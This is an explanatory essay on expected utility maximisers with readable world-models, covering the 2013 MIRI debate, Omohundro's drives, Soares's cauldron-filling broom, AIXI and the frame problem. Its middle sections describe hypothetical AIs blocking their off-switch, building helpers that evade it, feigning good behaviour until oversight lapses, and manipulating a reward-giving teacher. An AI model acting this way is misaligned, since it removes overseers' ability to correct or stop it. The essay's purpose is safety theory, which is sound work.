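# Expected utility maximisers with explicit logical world-models, and the choice between transparent and opaque representations

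## The agent that the classic risk arguments describe

An expected utility maximiser is an agent with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists have long used this idea to describe how people choose under uncertainty, and in the 2000s writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence applied it to machines. Discussions of their work often picture a machine that also stores its knowledge of the world in logical sentences that a person could read.

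The design has four parts, which a warehouse robot can illustrate. Its store of readable knowledge contains sentences such as "parcel 7 is on shelf 3", "the short aisle is wet" and "wheels may slip on a wet floor". Its predictor applies these sentences to a possible action and returns the outcomes that could follow, each with a probability. Taking the short aisle could lead to an early delivery or a broken parcel, while taking the long aisle would lead to a delivery one minute later. The utility function gives each outcome a number. A search then compares the routes and picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. The store and the predictor together form the robot's world-model, the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what would follow from an action.

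An engineer can look in the store to find out why the robot went the long way round. If she deletes the sentence about slipping, the robot takes the short aisle. An explicit representation is knowledge stored in this form, as separate symbols, sentences, rules or program code that someone can list and edit one at a time.

### Symbols, networks and two senses of transparency

Explicit representations are characteristic of symbolic AI, which dominated the field for much of its early history. Programmers encode expert knowledge as symbols and rules, and the program draws conclusions by applying one rule after another. For example, a medical program might contain the rule that a fever and a stiff neck are a reason to test for meningitis.

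A neural network has no such list. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts with arbitrary weights, compares the network's output with the right answer for an example, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough examples, the network can tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Its knowledge of cats is an opaque representation, spread over many learned numbers, none of which has a stated meaning. Today's large language models are neural networks.

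How a system stores knowledge is separate from how it chooses actions. A rule-based medical program may not maximise anything, and an engineer could replace the robot's predictor with a neural network without changing the utility function or the search.

"Transparent" also has two senses here. Traceability means that a person can follow the steps from input to output. A lender's rule sheet is traceable because anyone can follow a rule such as "if the applicant has missed two payments, refuse the loan". Grounding means that a person knows what each internal symbol or quantity stands for in the world. A fuel gauge's reading is grounded because the driver knows it stands for the amount of fuel in the tank, even without knowing how the gauge works. A large neural network has little of either, since its arithmetic has far too many steps for anyone to follow and its numbers come without meanings.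 A symbolic program is usually traceable, but whether its labels also provide grounding is disputed.

A decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict, can have traceability without grounding. An example comes from a 2013 conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of safe AI (MIRI 2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, offered the single decision tree as something a person can just read out. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disagreed. Each question in the tree may be a hyperplane, which tests whether a weighted sum of many measurements falls on one side of a boundary or the other, and a reader who cannot interpret the boundary has learned little from seeing which side a case fell on. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that one would also want to know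 why the tree used that hyperplane.

### What the risk arguments need

The best-known early statement of the risk does not rely on the four-part design. In a 2006 draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (published in 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that "AIs" refers to minds in general, or to optimisation processes in general, which include natural selection, a mindless process that produces complex machinery. He thought two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. One of his routes to catastrophe starts with researchers who combine working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combination works, yet believe it will be friendly. Such a system is close to the opposite of a machine with a readable store of sentences. The argument depends on a process that steers the world strongly toward some target, and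 on builders who are wrong about the target. Yudkowsky (2004) had already remarked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), likewise defined his subject by performance. A superintelligent system is "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, who read the book in draft, said in the 2013 conversation that it was all about the strategic picture. The book's thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* page gives two exceptions, a system whose goal is to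 use as few resources as possible and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Both are exceptions because of what their goals are. How the system stores its goal, or anything else, makes no difference, so the thesis requires competent goal-directed behaviour but no particular architecture.

People often conflate three other claims about the readable maximiser, although a person can accept any one of them and reject the others. The first is that advanced AI will have this form. The second is that engineers should give AI this form because it would be safer. The third is that the form is a simplified model that helps in thinking about goal-directed systems, whatever they consist of.

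### The forecast

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, came closest to making the forecast. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in early 2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said he did not care whether the system was made of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He assumed no architecture at the outset but expected almost all sufficiently powerful systems to converge on one.

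The argument starts with a system capable enough to improve its own software. An improvement benefits the system for the rest of its existence, but an accidental change to its goals also lasts that long, and would be very bad by its current goals. At first the goals may be implicit, "buried, encoded in an algorithm". If the system can foresee that later versions will modify themselves too, it has reason to state its present goals clearly, so that those versions serve them. Realistic goals also conflict. A machine that is to play both chess and checkers must weigh one against the other, and a utility function can express those weights. Omohundro added the coherence argument from economics, which says that an agent with circular preferences can lose resources and get nothing in return. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his website, concludes that systems that redesign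 themselves will have a drive "to represent their utility functions explicitly".

This supports only part of the four-part design. The coherence argument concerns behaviour, and a system can behave as if it maximised a utility function without having one written inside it. Only the argument from self-modification gives a reason for writing one down, and it applies to systems that rewrite themselves with foresight. Even then, the machine might write the function in a notation no person could read. Omohundro's argument doesn't imply anything about whether the rest of the machine's knowledge, such as the facts about shelves and wet floors, would be explicit.

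### The design target

MIRI's staff wanted something like the four-part design but did not expect it to arrive by default. In the 2013 conversation Luke Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He contrasted this with autopilot software, where engineers pass over the easiest architecture because they want guarantees about how the system will behave. Yudkowsky made the same distinction when Steinhardt suggested that it mattered whether one was presupposing a utility maximiser. He said that Friendly AI, his name for an AI that reliably acts for people's good, "looks like that", whereas a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful machine with a worthless goal, could start as a "big soup of heuristics" and only later turn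 itself into an agent with something like utilities and beliefs. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagreed with this.

Yudkowsky had already argued for the target on engineering grounds in the 2006 draft. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does multiplication, but engineers can build chips that multiply reliably because they use only designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer has to vouch for one bridge, not for every possible structure. In the published chapter, Yudkowsky applied this argument to the techniques of the day. He considered neural networks opaque and hard to make transparent, and he thought evolutionary programming produced code that did what its users asked under the conditions they had tested but might also do something else. Neither, in his view, suited a machine that had to keep exactly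 the same goal while improving itself many times. He had pursued the same ambition earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where he set out the cognitive architecture he thought a benevolent AI required.

In 2013 Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an AI that can make its user happy only by making the user smile. This works ten thousand times. Then the AI becomes able to produce smiles directly, covers everything with smiley faces, and nobody is happy. Steinhardt called this AI extraordinarily dysfunctional, and Amodei found it odd that a system could have such a detailed model of what makes people smile and such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had a record of its behaviour but could not see its internal workings.

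This reply rests partly on a difference between beliefs and values. If a fault makes a machine believe that things fall upward, its predictions fail and the undamaged parts of the system can detect the error, but a fault that changes a tenth of its utility function makes no prediction fail. Yudkowsky therefore demanded that the rule behind the machine's values be explicit, though he let much of the rest be learned. He estimated that the rule itself was ten per cent of the work, and that the other ninety per cent was building an AI in which the rule kept its effect through repeated self-improvement.

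Yudkowsky's opponents doubted that safety has to be built into an AI's foundations. Amodei thought that a perceptual module whose inner workings nobody understood need not make the whole system dangerous. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work researchers do, the later in development they can add its results. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the discussion assumed that at some point someone would give a machine its utility function and start it, when there would probably be many chances to test and learn first. Yudkowsky conceded that Friendly AI could be much easier than he expected if the concepts inside AI systems turned out to be naturally transparent. Amodei thought the whole debate depended on whether those concepts would be transparent.

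### How logical the target was

Yudkowsky preferred probabilistic models of the world to logical ones, so it is only partly right to say that MIRI wanted a logical AI. When Steinhardt said that Yudkowsky seemed to be advocating a theorem-prover, and Amodei summed him up as the one who wanted formal guarantees, Yudkowsky replied that he was not in favour of formal systems as people then built them. He said that first-order logic, the standard language for statements about objects and their properties, was "not a good fit for the environment". It fits transistors, which is why chip designers can prove so much about their circuits. The models he preferred for the world outside included Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others.

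His plan used logic more narrowly, to prove theorems about the machine's reasoning, for instance that it would go on approximating correct probabilistic inference after each change to its own code. A small chance of error at every self-modification would add up over many of them, so he wanted that core to be as reliable as a proof. He was fairly relaxed about other components. Asked about a vision system of the kind Google might sell, he said he would basically be happy to include one in a Friendly AI if it used a well-understood learning algorithm, kept its learned parameters separate and made no decisions about policy. He did not want to include a mass of evolved programs that nobody understood.

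So the robot with a store of logical sentences doesn't match what Yudkowsky had in mind, at least by 2013. He rejected the store of sentences but kept the explicit values. He didn't admire neural networks either. The 2006 draft compares the early hopes for them to alchemy, and in the conversation he thought they had lost out, until Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Muehlhauser's guess that a kluge of machine learning would come first has held up much better.

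### The idealisation

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's first technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (December 2014), relies mostly on the claim that the maximiser is a useful idealisation. Its list of problems does follow the parts of the design. The headings include realistic world-models, decision theory, value learning and logical uncertainty, which is about how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement it has not yet proved or refuted. None of these topics requires the system's knowledge to be in readable sentences. On the page for the retitled version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI explained that little is known about how superintelligent systems will be designed, so the research aims at basic concepts and theory likely to be useful later.

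Yudkowsky had defended this approach in 2013 by arguing that anyone trying to build a theorem-prover should first know how an ideal one would work with unlimited computing power, and that the same holds for AI meant to act on human values. He also granted that full Bayesian updating, the ideal way to revise beliefs on evidence, takes more computation than any real machine can do. A forecast that real machines will update this way would therefore be wrong, but the ideal is still useful to study if conclusions about it carry over to systems that only approximate it. The agenda also concerns designs that people are meant to build, since Soares and Fallenstein put their work on world-models and decision theory under the heading "Highly Reliable Agent Designs".

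## Choosing an action by its expected utility

The warehouse robot's choice between two aisles comes down to a short calculation. It gives each possible action a the score

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o that could follow action a. P(o | a) is the probability of o if the robot takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. Suppose an early delivery has a utility of 10, a delivery one minute later has a utility of 8, and a broken parcel has a utility of −50. Suppose also that the world-model predicts a one-in-ten chance of breaking the parcel in the short aisle. The short aisle then scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 and the long aisle scores 8, so the robot takes the long aisle. Without the sentence about slipping, the short aisle would score 10 and the robot would take it.

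If the engineer adds 100 to every utility, or doubles them all, the robot makes the same choices. She therefore has to get right only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which here make a broken parcel thirty times as bad as a minute's delay. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

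### A broom that fills a cauldron

In a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) gave a well-known example of the rule going wrong. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Soares imagined the spell as a computer program that Mickey writes, with a utility function, a predictor and a search like the warehouse robot's. In mathematics, "argmax" means picking the option with the highest score. Soares called the broom's search "sorta-argmax" because the broom may not have time to evaluate every action. He granted that accurate prediction and clever search are most of the problem of AI, but thought this outline was enough to predict what a competent version would do.

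Suppose U is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an action is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. The broom considers three actions and predicts their results. The probabilities here are again invented. Filling the cauldron succeeds with probability 0.95, since the cauldron may leak or someone may tip it over. Filling it and standing guard succeeds with probability 0.99. If the broom also blocks its own off-switch, so that nobody can stop it halfway, the probability is 0.999. The broom chooses the third action because it has the highest expected utility.

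The margin is only 0.009, but the rule selects the action with the highest score, however small its lead. This is why a goal that looks modest can lack a natural stopping point. A full cauldron earns at most one point, but the probability of earning it can always go up a little. As Soares pointed out, a broom that is 99.9% sure of success will use any spare resources to become surer, perhaps by fetching more water in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

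The other fault is that U leaves out nearly everything Mickey cares about. Yudkowsky used the same cauldron in a 2016 talk at Stanford, the source for MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He suggested that if a full cauldron adds one point, a flooded workshop might subtract ten and a death a thousand or more. Leaving these out starts to matter when the broom can do more than fill the cauldron or leave it empty.

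Mickey might therefore subtract penalties from U. The middle column of the table subtracts a small effort penalty, from 0.001 for plain filling to 0.010 for the two most laborious plans. The last column also subtracts 0.1 for touching the switch. The table also includes a fourth action, enchanting a second broom that carries on if Mickey stops the first.

| Action | No cost | Cost for effort | Effort, and touching the switch |
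|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Fill and guard | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Fill, guard and block the switch | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.889 |
| Fill, guard and enchant a second broom | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

The penalty for effort is too small to change which action ranks first. The penalty for touching the switch does remove that plan from first place. If only the first three actions were available, the broom would then stand guard. With the fourth available, it makes a second broom, which defeats the purpose of the switch without touching it. Yudkowsky called this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". His example was another version of the smile-producing AI, whose programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin. The AI's next best plan is to make people's brains produce more of their own opiates.

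A general penalty for side effects would remove the need to list bad plans one by one, but it is hard to define. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky first tried counting how many parts of the world an action disturbs. Once the agent's world-model includes gravity, every movement disturbs every particle within reach, so all actions get the same penalty. Their ranking therefore does not change, and the broom goes back to blocking the switch. He then tried measuring how far the world departs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent that cured cancer under this penalty would have a reason to make sure the patients still died, because that would keep the death statistics unchanged.

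### Instrumental goals

The broom's preference for staying switched on comes from the expected-utility calculation, not from a wish to survive written into its program. Suppose an agent would reach its goal with probability g if it kept running, and would fail if someone switched it off, which has probability s. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, its expected utility is (1 − s) × g. Anything that lowers s without lowering g raises the expected utility, whatever the goal is. Staying on is therefore an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. Soares borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent out for milk takes the safer of two roads because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed.

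This is a simple derivation of one of Omohundro's drives, and it shows when the drive arises. The world-model has to predict that someone may press the switch and that blocking it would help, and the search has to find the plan to block it. If the broom's world-model doesn't include switches, blocking one adds nothing to the expected utility it calculates. Soares said the danger applies to systems that are good enough at modelling their surroundings.

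The obvious repair is to make U depend on the switch. Until someone presses it, the broom gets utility 1 for a full cauldron, and after that it gets utility 1 for suspending itself safely. This gives the broom an incentive to influence the switch whenever one task is more likely to succeed than the other. If suspension succeeds with probability 0.999 and filling with 0.99, the broom does best by pressing its own switch or provoking Mickey into pressing it. If suspension is less likely to succeed than filling, it does best by keeping Mickey away from the switch.

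Mickey could try to even out the two cases with a correction θ, which the broom adds to its utility whenever the switch is on:

θ = (best expected utility from filling) − (best expected utility from suspending)

With the numbers above, θ is −0.009, both cases are worth 0.99, and the broom gains nothing by influencing the switch. But θ also cancels the loss from a broken switch. If the broom makes suspension harder, the best score from suspending falls, θ rises by the same amount, and the total does not change. The broom therefore behaves as if nobody will ever press the switch. It may delete the code connected to the switch as useless, or build helpers that ignore it. Soares wanted a broom that an operator can switch over, that has no reason to influence the switch, and that has a reason to keep it working. In 2017 he knew of no utility function with all of these properties.

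### What an inspector can read

If the broom stores its list of actions and scores in readable form, an inspector who pauses the program before the broom moves can find out why it is about to block the switch. She sees blocking at the top of the ranked list and the predictions behind each score, including one that Mickey may press the switch before the cauldron is full. She also sees that U's only term, for fullness, determined the ranking. To check her explanation, she can delete the prediction about Mickey and rerun the search, and blocking loses its advantage. A network trained to go directly from camera images to movements has no such list.

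This kind of record could reveal things that tests of behaviour miss. In the story about smiles, the AI eventually becomes able to model its programmers. It predicts that they will edit its utility function if they notice its plans, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer interfere. Months of good behaviour would give the programmers no evidence about those plans. If the agent were fully readable, they could find the prediction in its world-model and see that the scores of its plans depended on it.

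The broom runs the same loop whether or not anyone reads the record. A readable record makes the broom safer only if someone reads it in time, recognises the harm and can stop the broom. The broom's top-ranked action removes that person's ability to stop it. The inspector therefore has to approve each plan before the broom acts on it, and this safeguard is separate from the agent's design.

Harm is also harder to recognise in a strong planner's plans than in those of a broom with four options. Yudkowsky observed that anyone who could predict every move of a modern chess program would have to play as well as it does. A spectator can be confident that the program will win without knowing how. Similarly, an inspector might read a thousand-step plan, find each step intelligible and harmless, and miss their combined effect.

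A readable utility function also does not show what would maximise it. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed the goal of increasing the compression of data from the environment. Schmidhuber reasoned that science and art both find patterns, which let a system store the same data in less space. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could score far higher by building a device that produces encrypted, random-looking data and then reveals the key, which would allow the whole stream to be compressed to almost nothing. Although the goal was easy to read, finding this problem required searching for its maximum. Soares made a related point in a note to his talk. He wanted to understand what kind of cognitive work a system does and how that work relates to its objectives, and he wrote that standard research on algorithmic transparency doesn't really address this.

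### Limiting the depth of the search

A person who understands the search can also restrict it. If she limits the broom to plans of at most ten steps, she knows what the limit means, which she wouldn't know if she had shrunk a neural network instead. The limit makes the broom less capable, but it makes the broom safe only if harmful plans are longer than useful ones, and there is no general reason to expect that. A ten-step limit would stop the broom from filling the cauldron if that takes twenty trips to the well, but the broom might still be able to block the switch in one step by jamming a stick behind the lever.

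The number of steps also depends on how the programmer divides up actions. If the broom can send messages, "Order a pump" is a single step, however much follows from it. A short horizon also hides late consequences. If the flood comes at step twelve, a ten-step search doesn't predict it, so a penalty for flooding can't affect the score. Nobody knows in advance at what depth dangerous plans begin, so the programmer can't set the limit just below it. The same is true of a limit on computing time.

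### AIXI

The broom had a short list of actions and ready-made probabilities. AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has neither restriction. It begins with no knowledge of its surroundings and considers every possible course of action up to the end of its life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its simplest version in one line. With M for the general-purpose computer that Hutter calls U, the action in cycle k is

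aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

where q ranges over all programs for which M(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

In each cycle, up to the last cycle m, the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and a reward r, which is a number. The rightmost sum in the formula is over programs q. Each program is a hypothesis about the world, written as complete instructions for turning the agent's actions into observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has experienced so far. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q), so shorter programs count for more. If just two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, and AIXI treats the shorter one as four times as likely.

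The square bracket holds the total reward still to come, which corresponds to U(o). The alternating terms on the left describe the search. At each future cycle, AIXI averages over the world's possible responses and maximises over its own possible actions, much as a chess player considers a move, the possible replies, and the best answer to each.

According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, this agent is optimal in the sense that no other has a higher expected reward over all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent may still collect more reward in a particular environment.

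AIXI separates the decision rule from the readable store of knowledge more sharply than any other design. Its rule fits on one line and specifies exactly how AIXI chooses, but an inspector could learn very little from it about what AIXI believes. AIXI's knowledge is in the programs that fit its experience. Those programs have no labelled parts, and AIXI's ontology, the kinds of thing it distinguishes, is only implicit in them. Logical deduction is not part of the architecture, and Hutter thought that early AI had gone wrong by concentrating on it.

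The simple rule also leaves the safety questions open. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and a teacher who hands out rewards. He thought the robot would probably improve itself, since this would help it collect reward, and he listed manipulating or threatening the teacher as another possible way to get more. He left the question of whether such an agent would be friendly or psychopathic to mathematical study. Soares said in 2017 that with an arbitrarily large computer he could use something like AIXI to change the future drastically in no particular direction, but that he still couldn't write a program that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

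No computer can run AIXI exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that by default it isn't even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. One obstacle is that it can be impossible for any such program to decide whether two actions have the same value. The other is that the usual definition of value for an agent with an unlimited future counts only futures that go on forever. If the agent accepts an action within a small margin of the best, and value is instead defined step by step, the agent is limit computable.

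Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI can't model itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable. They report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this problem. A real agent would also have to handle logical uncertainty, since it can't finish every calculation.

### The cost of scoring every plan

Even with a finite horizon and a known model of the world, a complete search soon becomes impractical. If an agent has A possible actions per cycle and the world has X possible responses, there are (A × X)^m different futures over m cycles. With ten actions and ten responses, five cycles give 100^5, or ten billion, futures, which a machine that scores a billion per second can search in ten seconds. Ten cycles give 100^10, which would take the same machine about 3,200 years. Chess presents the same difficulty. Yudkowsky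 recalled that in 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that 47 years later the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion with a search that only approximated Shannon's.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built an agent that samples futures instead of listing them. It grows a tree of possible actions and responses, starting from the present. In each round it walks down the tree, preferring actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, and adds one new branch at the end. It then plays out the remaining cycles with random actions and uses the total reward to update the averages along its path. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average. The agent learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

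An inspector can still examine the steps of such a search, since the program can record every sample, but they explain the choice less well. Suppose the broom tests "fill and guard" and "fill, guard and block the switch" with 100 simulated futures each. The true probabilities of success are 0.99 and 0.999, but in about one run in three all 200 simulations succeed. Both plans then score 1, and whether the broom blocks the switch depends on how the program breaks ties. The inspector can trace this choice completely but will learn only that it was luck. Plans that the search never sampled have no score, so their absence from the list is not evidence that the broom would reject them.

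Veness and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows, the estimates approach the exact values and the chance of picking an inferior action goes to zero. Under the original U, leaving the switch alone is the inferior action, so more computing reduces the chance that the agent leaves it alone by luck, which is worse for Mickey.

The predictions need approximating as well. Veness and colleagues replaced AIXI's programs with a weighted mixture of small decision trees, which use the most recent bits of the agent's history to give a probability for the next bit. One of their example trees gives a probability of 0.3 that a 1 follows the string 1110. A person can follow that step easily, but the tree doesn't show what the bits stand for. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large neural network trained to predict internet text can count as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor,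 with planning added on top. An inspector of that system could read the ranked plans and see that blocking the switch scored 0.999, but the reasons for that score would be in an opaque representation.

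## Writing knowledge of the world in logic

People learn little from a planner's ranked list of options if they cannot read the predictions behind the scores. One way to make those predictions readable is to write the world-model as sentences of formal logic and have the agent derive its predictions from them. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) proposed such a machine, called a reasoning program. It stores its beliefs and goals as sentences, looks for a course of action that it can prove will reach the goal, and carries it out. Its store is readable, like the warehouse robot's, but it has no utility function or probabilities, so it does not use the robot's decision rule.

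McCarthy and Hayes considered breeding programs by simulated natural selection as a way to get an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence. They expected their own approach to succeed sooner, and they thought breeding looked dangerous because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control". They were equally unimpressed by the idea, later central to AIXI, that intelligence consists in predicting a sequence of experiences. Someone who follows a football game well predicts that a tired team will start to fumble, not the play of light and shadow on his eyes. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a notation for the first sort of knowledge.

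### A plan found by deduction

Their notation is the situation calculus. In the version in *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005), a situation is a possible history of the world. S0 is the starting situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from taking action a in situation s. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to another. For example, "Holding(Parcel7, s)" means the robot is holding parcel 7 in situation s.

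Suppose the warehouse robot has to fetch parcel 7 from shelf 3 and bring it to the dock. Its store describes the starting situation and the available actions:

- In S0 the robot is at the dock, parcel 7 is on shelf 3, and the robot is holding nothing.
- The robot can do pickup(x) if it is at the shelf where x lies and is holding nothing. This is the action's precondition.
- After pickup(x), the robot is holding x, and x is no longer on the shelf. These are the action's effects.
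- The robot can always do go(p), and afterwards it is at place p.

The robot then asks a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, whether there is any situation in which it is at the dock and holding parcel 7. A suitable proof does more than answer yes, since it has to name such a situation:

do(go(Dock), do(pickup(Parcel7), do(go(Shelf3), S0)))

Read from the inside outwards, this is the plan to go to shelf 3, pick up parcel 7 and go to the dock. Brachman and Levesque use the same technique to clear a table with two blocks on it. Their program proves that a situation with a clear table exists, and the proof yields the four steps of picking up each block and putting it on the floor.

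Such a plan is fully traceable, because each step of the proof cites the sentences it depends on.

### What an action leaves unchanged

The proof of this plan has three gaps. Nothing in the store implies that parcel 7 is still on its shelf once the robot has driven there, that the gripper is still empty on arrival, or that the robot is still holding the parcel after driving back. A person would take all of this for granted, but a theorem prover can't derive it, because the sentences are compatible with a world in which driving to shelf 3 makes parcels vanish.

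McCarthy and Hayes met the same difficulty when they tried to prove that someone who looks up a friend's telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation with the friend. The proof failed until they added the hypothesis that looking up a number leaves the telephone in the caller's possession and the friend at home. A statement about what an action leaves unchanged is called a frame axiom. The frame problem is how to describe the effects of actions without writing a vast number of frame axioms.

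With n actions and m fluents, McCarthy and Hayes estimated that an author might need m × n frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque put the figure at about twice that, because facts that stay true and facts that stay false need separate axioms. The robot needs one sentence to infer that the parcel stays in its gripper on the way back and another to infer that the gripper stays empty on the way out. A warehouse with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents could therefore need 2 × 100 × 1,000 = 200,000 frame axioms. If each action changes five fluents, 500 sentences would describe all the changes.

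A person would replace all 200,000 with one rule, that an action leaves a fact alone unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this rule, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If the robot concludes that moving a chair won't change its colour, and then learns that the chair's destination is a pot of paint, it has to withdraw the conclusion. Researchers developed logics that allow such withdrawals, but in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple story that caused problems for these logics. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey. A logic that merely keeps changes to a minimum permits the expected ending, in which the turkey dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the turkey lives.

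In 1991 the logician Ray Reiter published a solution that stays within classical logic. For each fluent, the author lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and then declares both lists complete. The result for holding a parcel is a single sentence, called a successor-state axiom:

Holding(x, do(a, s)) if and only if a = pickup(x), or Holding(x, s) and a ≠ putdown(x)

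The robot is holding x after an action if the action was picking x up, or if the robot was already holding x and the action was not putting it down. This axiom applies to any action, so it covers driving without mentioning it. Driving is neither a pickup nor a putdown, so the gripper stays empty on the way out and full on the way back. A similar axiom for shelves covers the remaining case.

In the lecture *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, which includes some of Reiter's slides, Soutchanski (2025) counts one successor-state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action. This gives 1,100 sentences for the warehouse, which also describe the actions' effects. The count excludes the statements that differently named actions are different, which number on the order of A² but follow a fixed pattern. The successor-state axioms stay short as long as few actions affect each fluent.

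Soutchanski says that this solves the frame problem "sometimes". It works only if actions have definite results, happen one at a time and take no time, and if whoever writes the axioms has spelled out every indirect effect. If a spoon is resting in a teacup, moving the cup moves the spoon, and the axiom for the spoon's position has to include that effect. The declaration of completeness is a claim about the world that we can't check with logic. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, a forerunner of Reiter's proposal, notes that there is no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents, and suggests that probability might help.

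A compact set of sentences can also be slow to reason with. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor-state axioms with solving the problem of representation but treats inference as a separate problem. To find out what will be true after ten actions, the robot has to carry every fact through ten steps, including the facts that no action changes. With 1,000 facts, one plan takes 10,000 small inferences. Researchers had developed another notation, the fluent calculus, about a decade earlier, largely to avoid this, and Thielscher derived a new version of it. Researchers who build practical planners mostly use less expressive languages, because deduction in the richer logics takes too much computation.

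### Which facts matter

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical frame problem is more or less solved, but a wider one remains. A robot with something like human knowledge would store an enormous number of sentences and need to identify which of them an action bears on. If it takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, the important consequence is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the important consequence is that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood.

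A programmer could write rules about what is relevant in which context, but then the robot has to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it could do so only by picking out relevant features, which requires a broader context, and so on without end. One reply is that people also miss consequences of their actions, so a robot may stop after a reasonable amount of thought and sometimes be wrong. This lowers the standard from perfect to human-level judgement of relevance, which seems right for an engineer. But as the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out, it doesn't give the robot a method for deciding where to stop.

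Fodor also attacked the assumption that most actions change very little. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Logical notation can still express this change in one short sentence. But the example shows that "few actions affect each fact" is true only relative to a sensible ontology, and in the situation calculus the person who chooses the fluents supplies the ontology.

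### Preconditions that nobody listed

Successor-state axioms specify what an action changes, but not whether the robot can perform it. The precondition for picking up a parcel mentions the robot's position and its empty gripper, but the attempt will also fail if glue holds the parcel to the shelf or the gripper's motor has burnt out. The difficulty of listing every such obstacle is called the qualification problem. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could prevent their telephone call, including a page torn out of the phone book and a blind caller, and pointed out that they could think of as many more as they wished.

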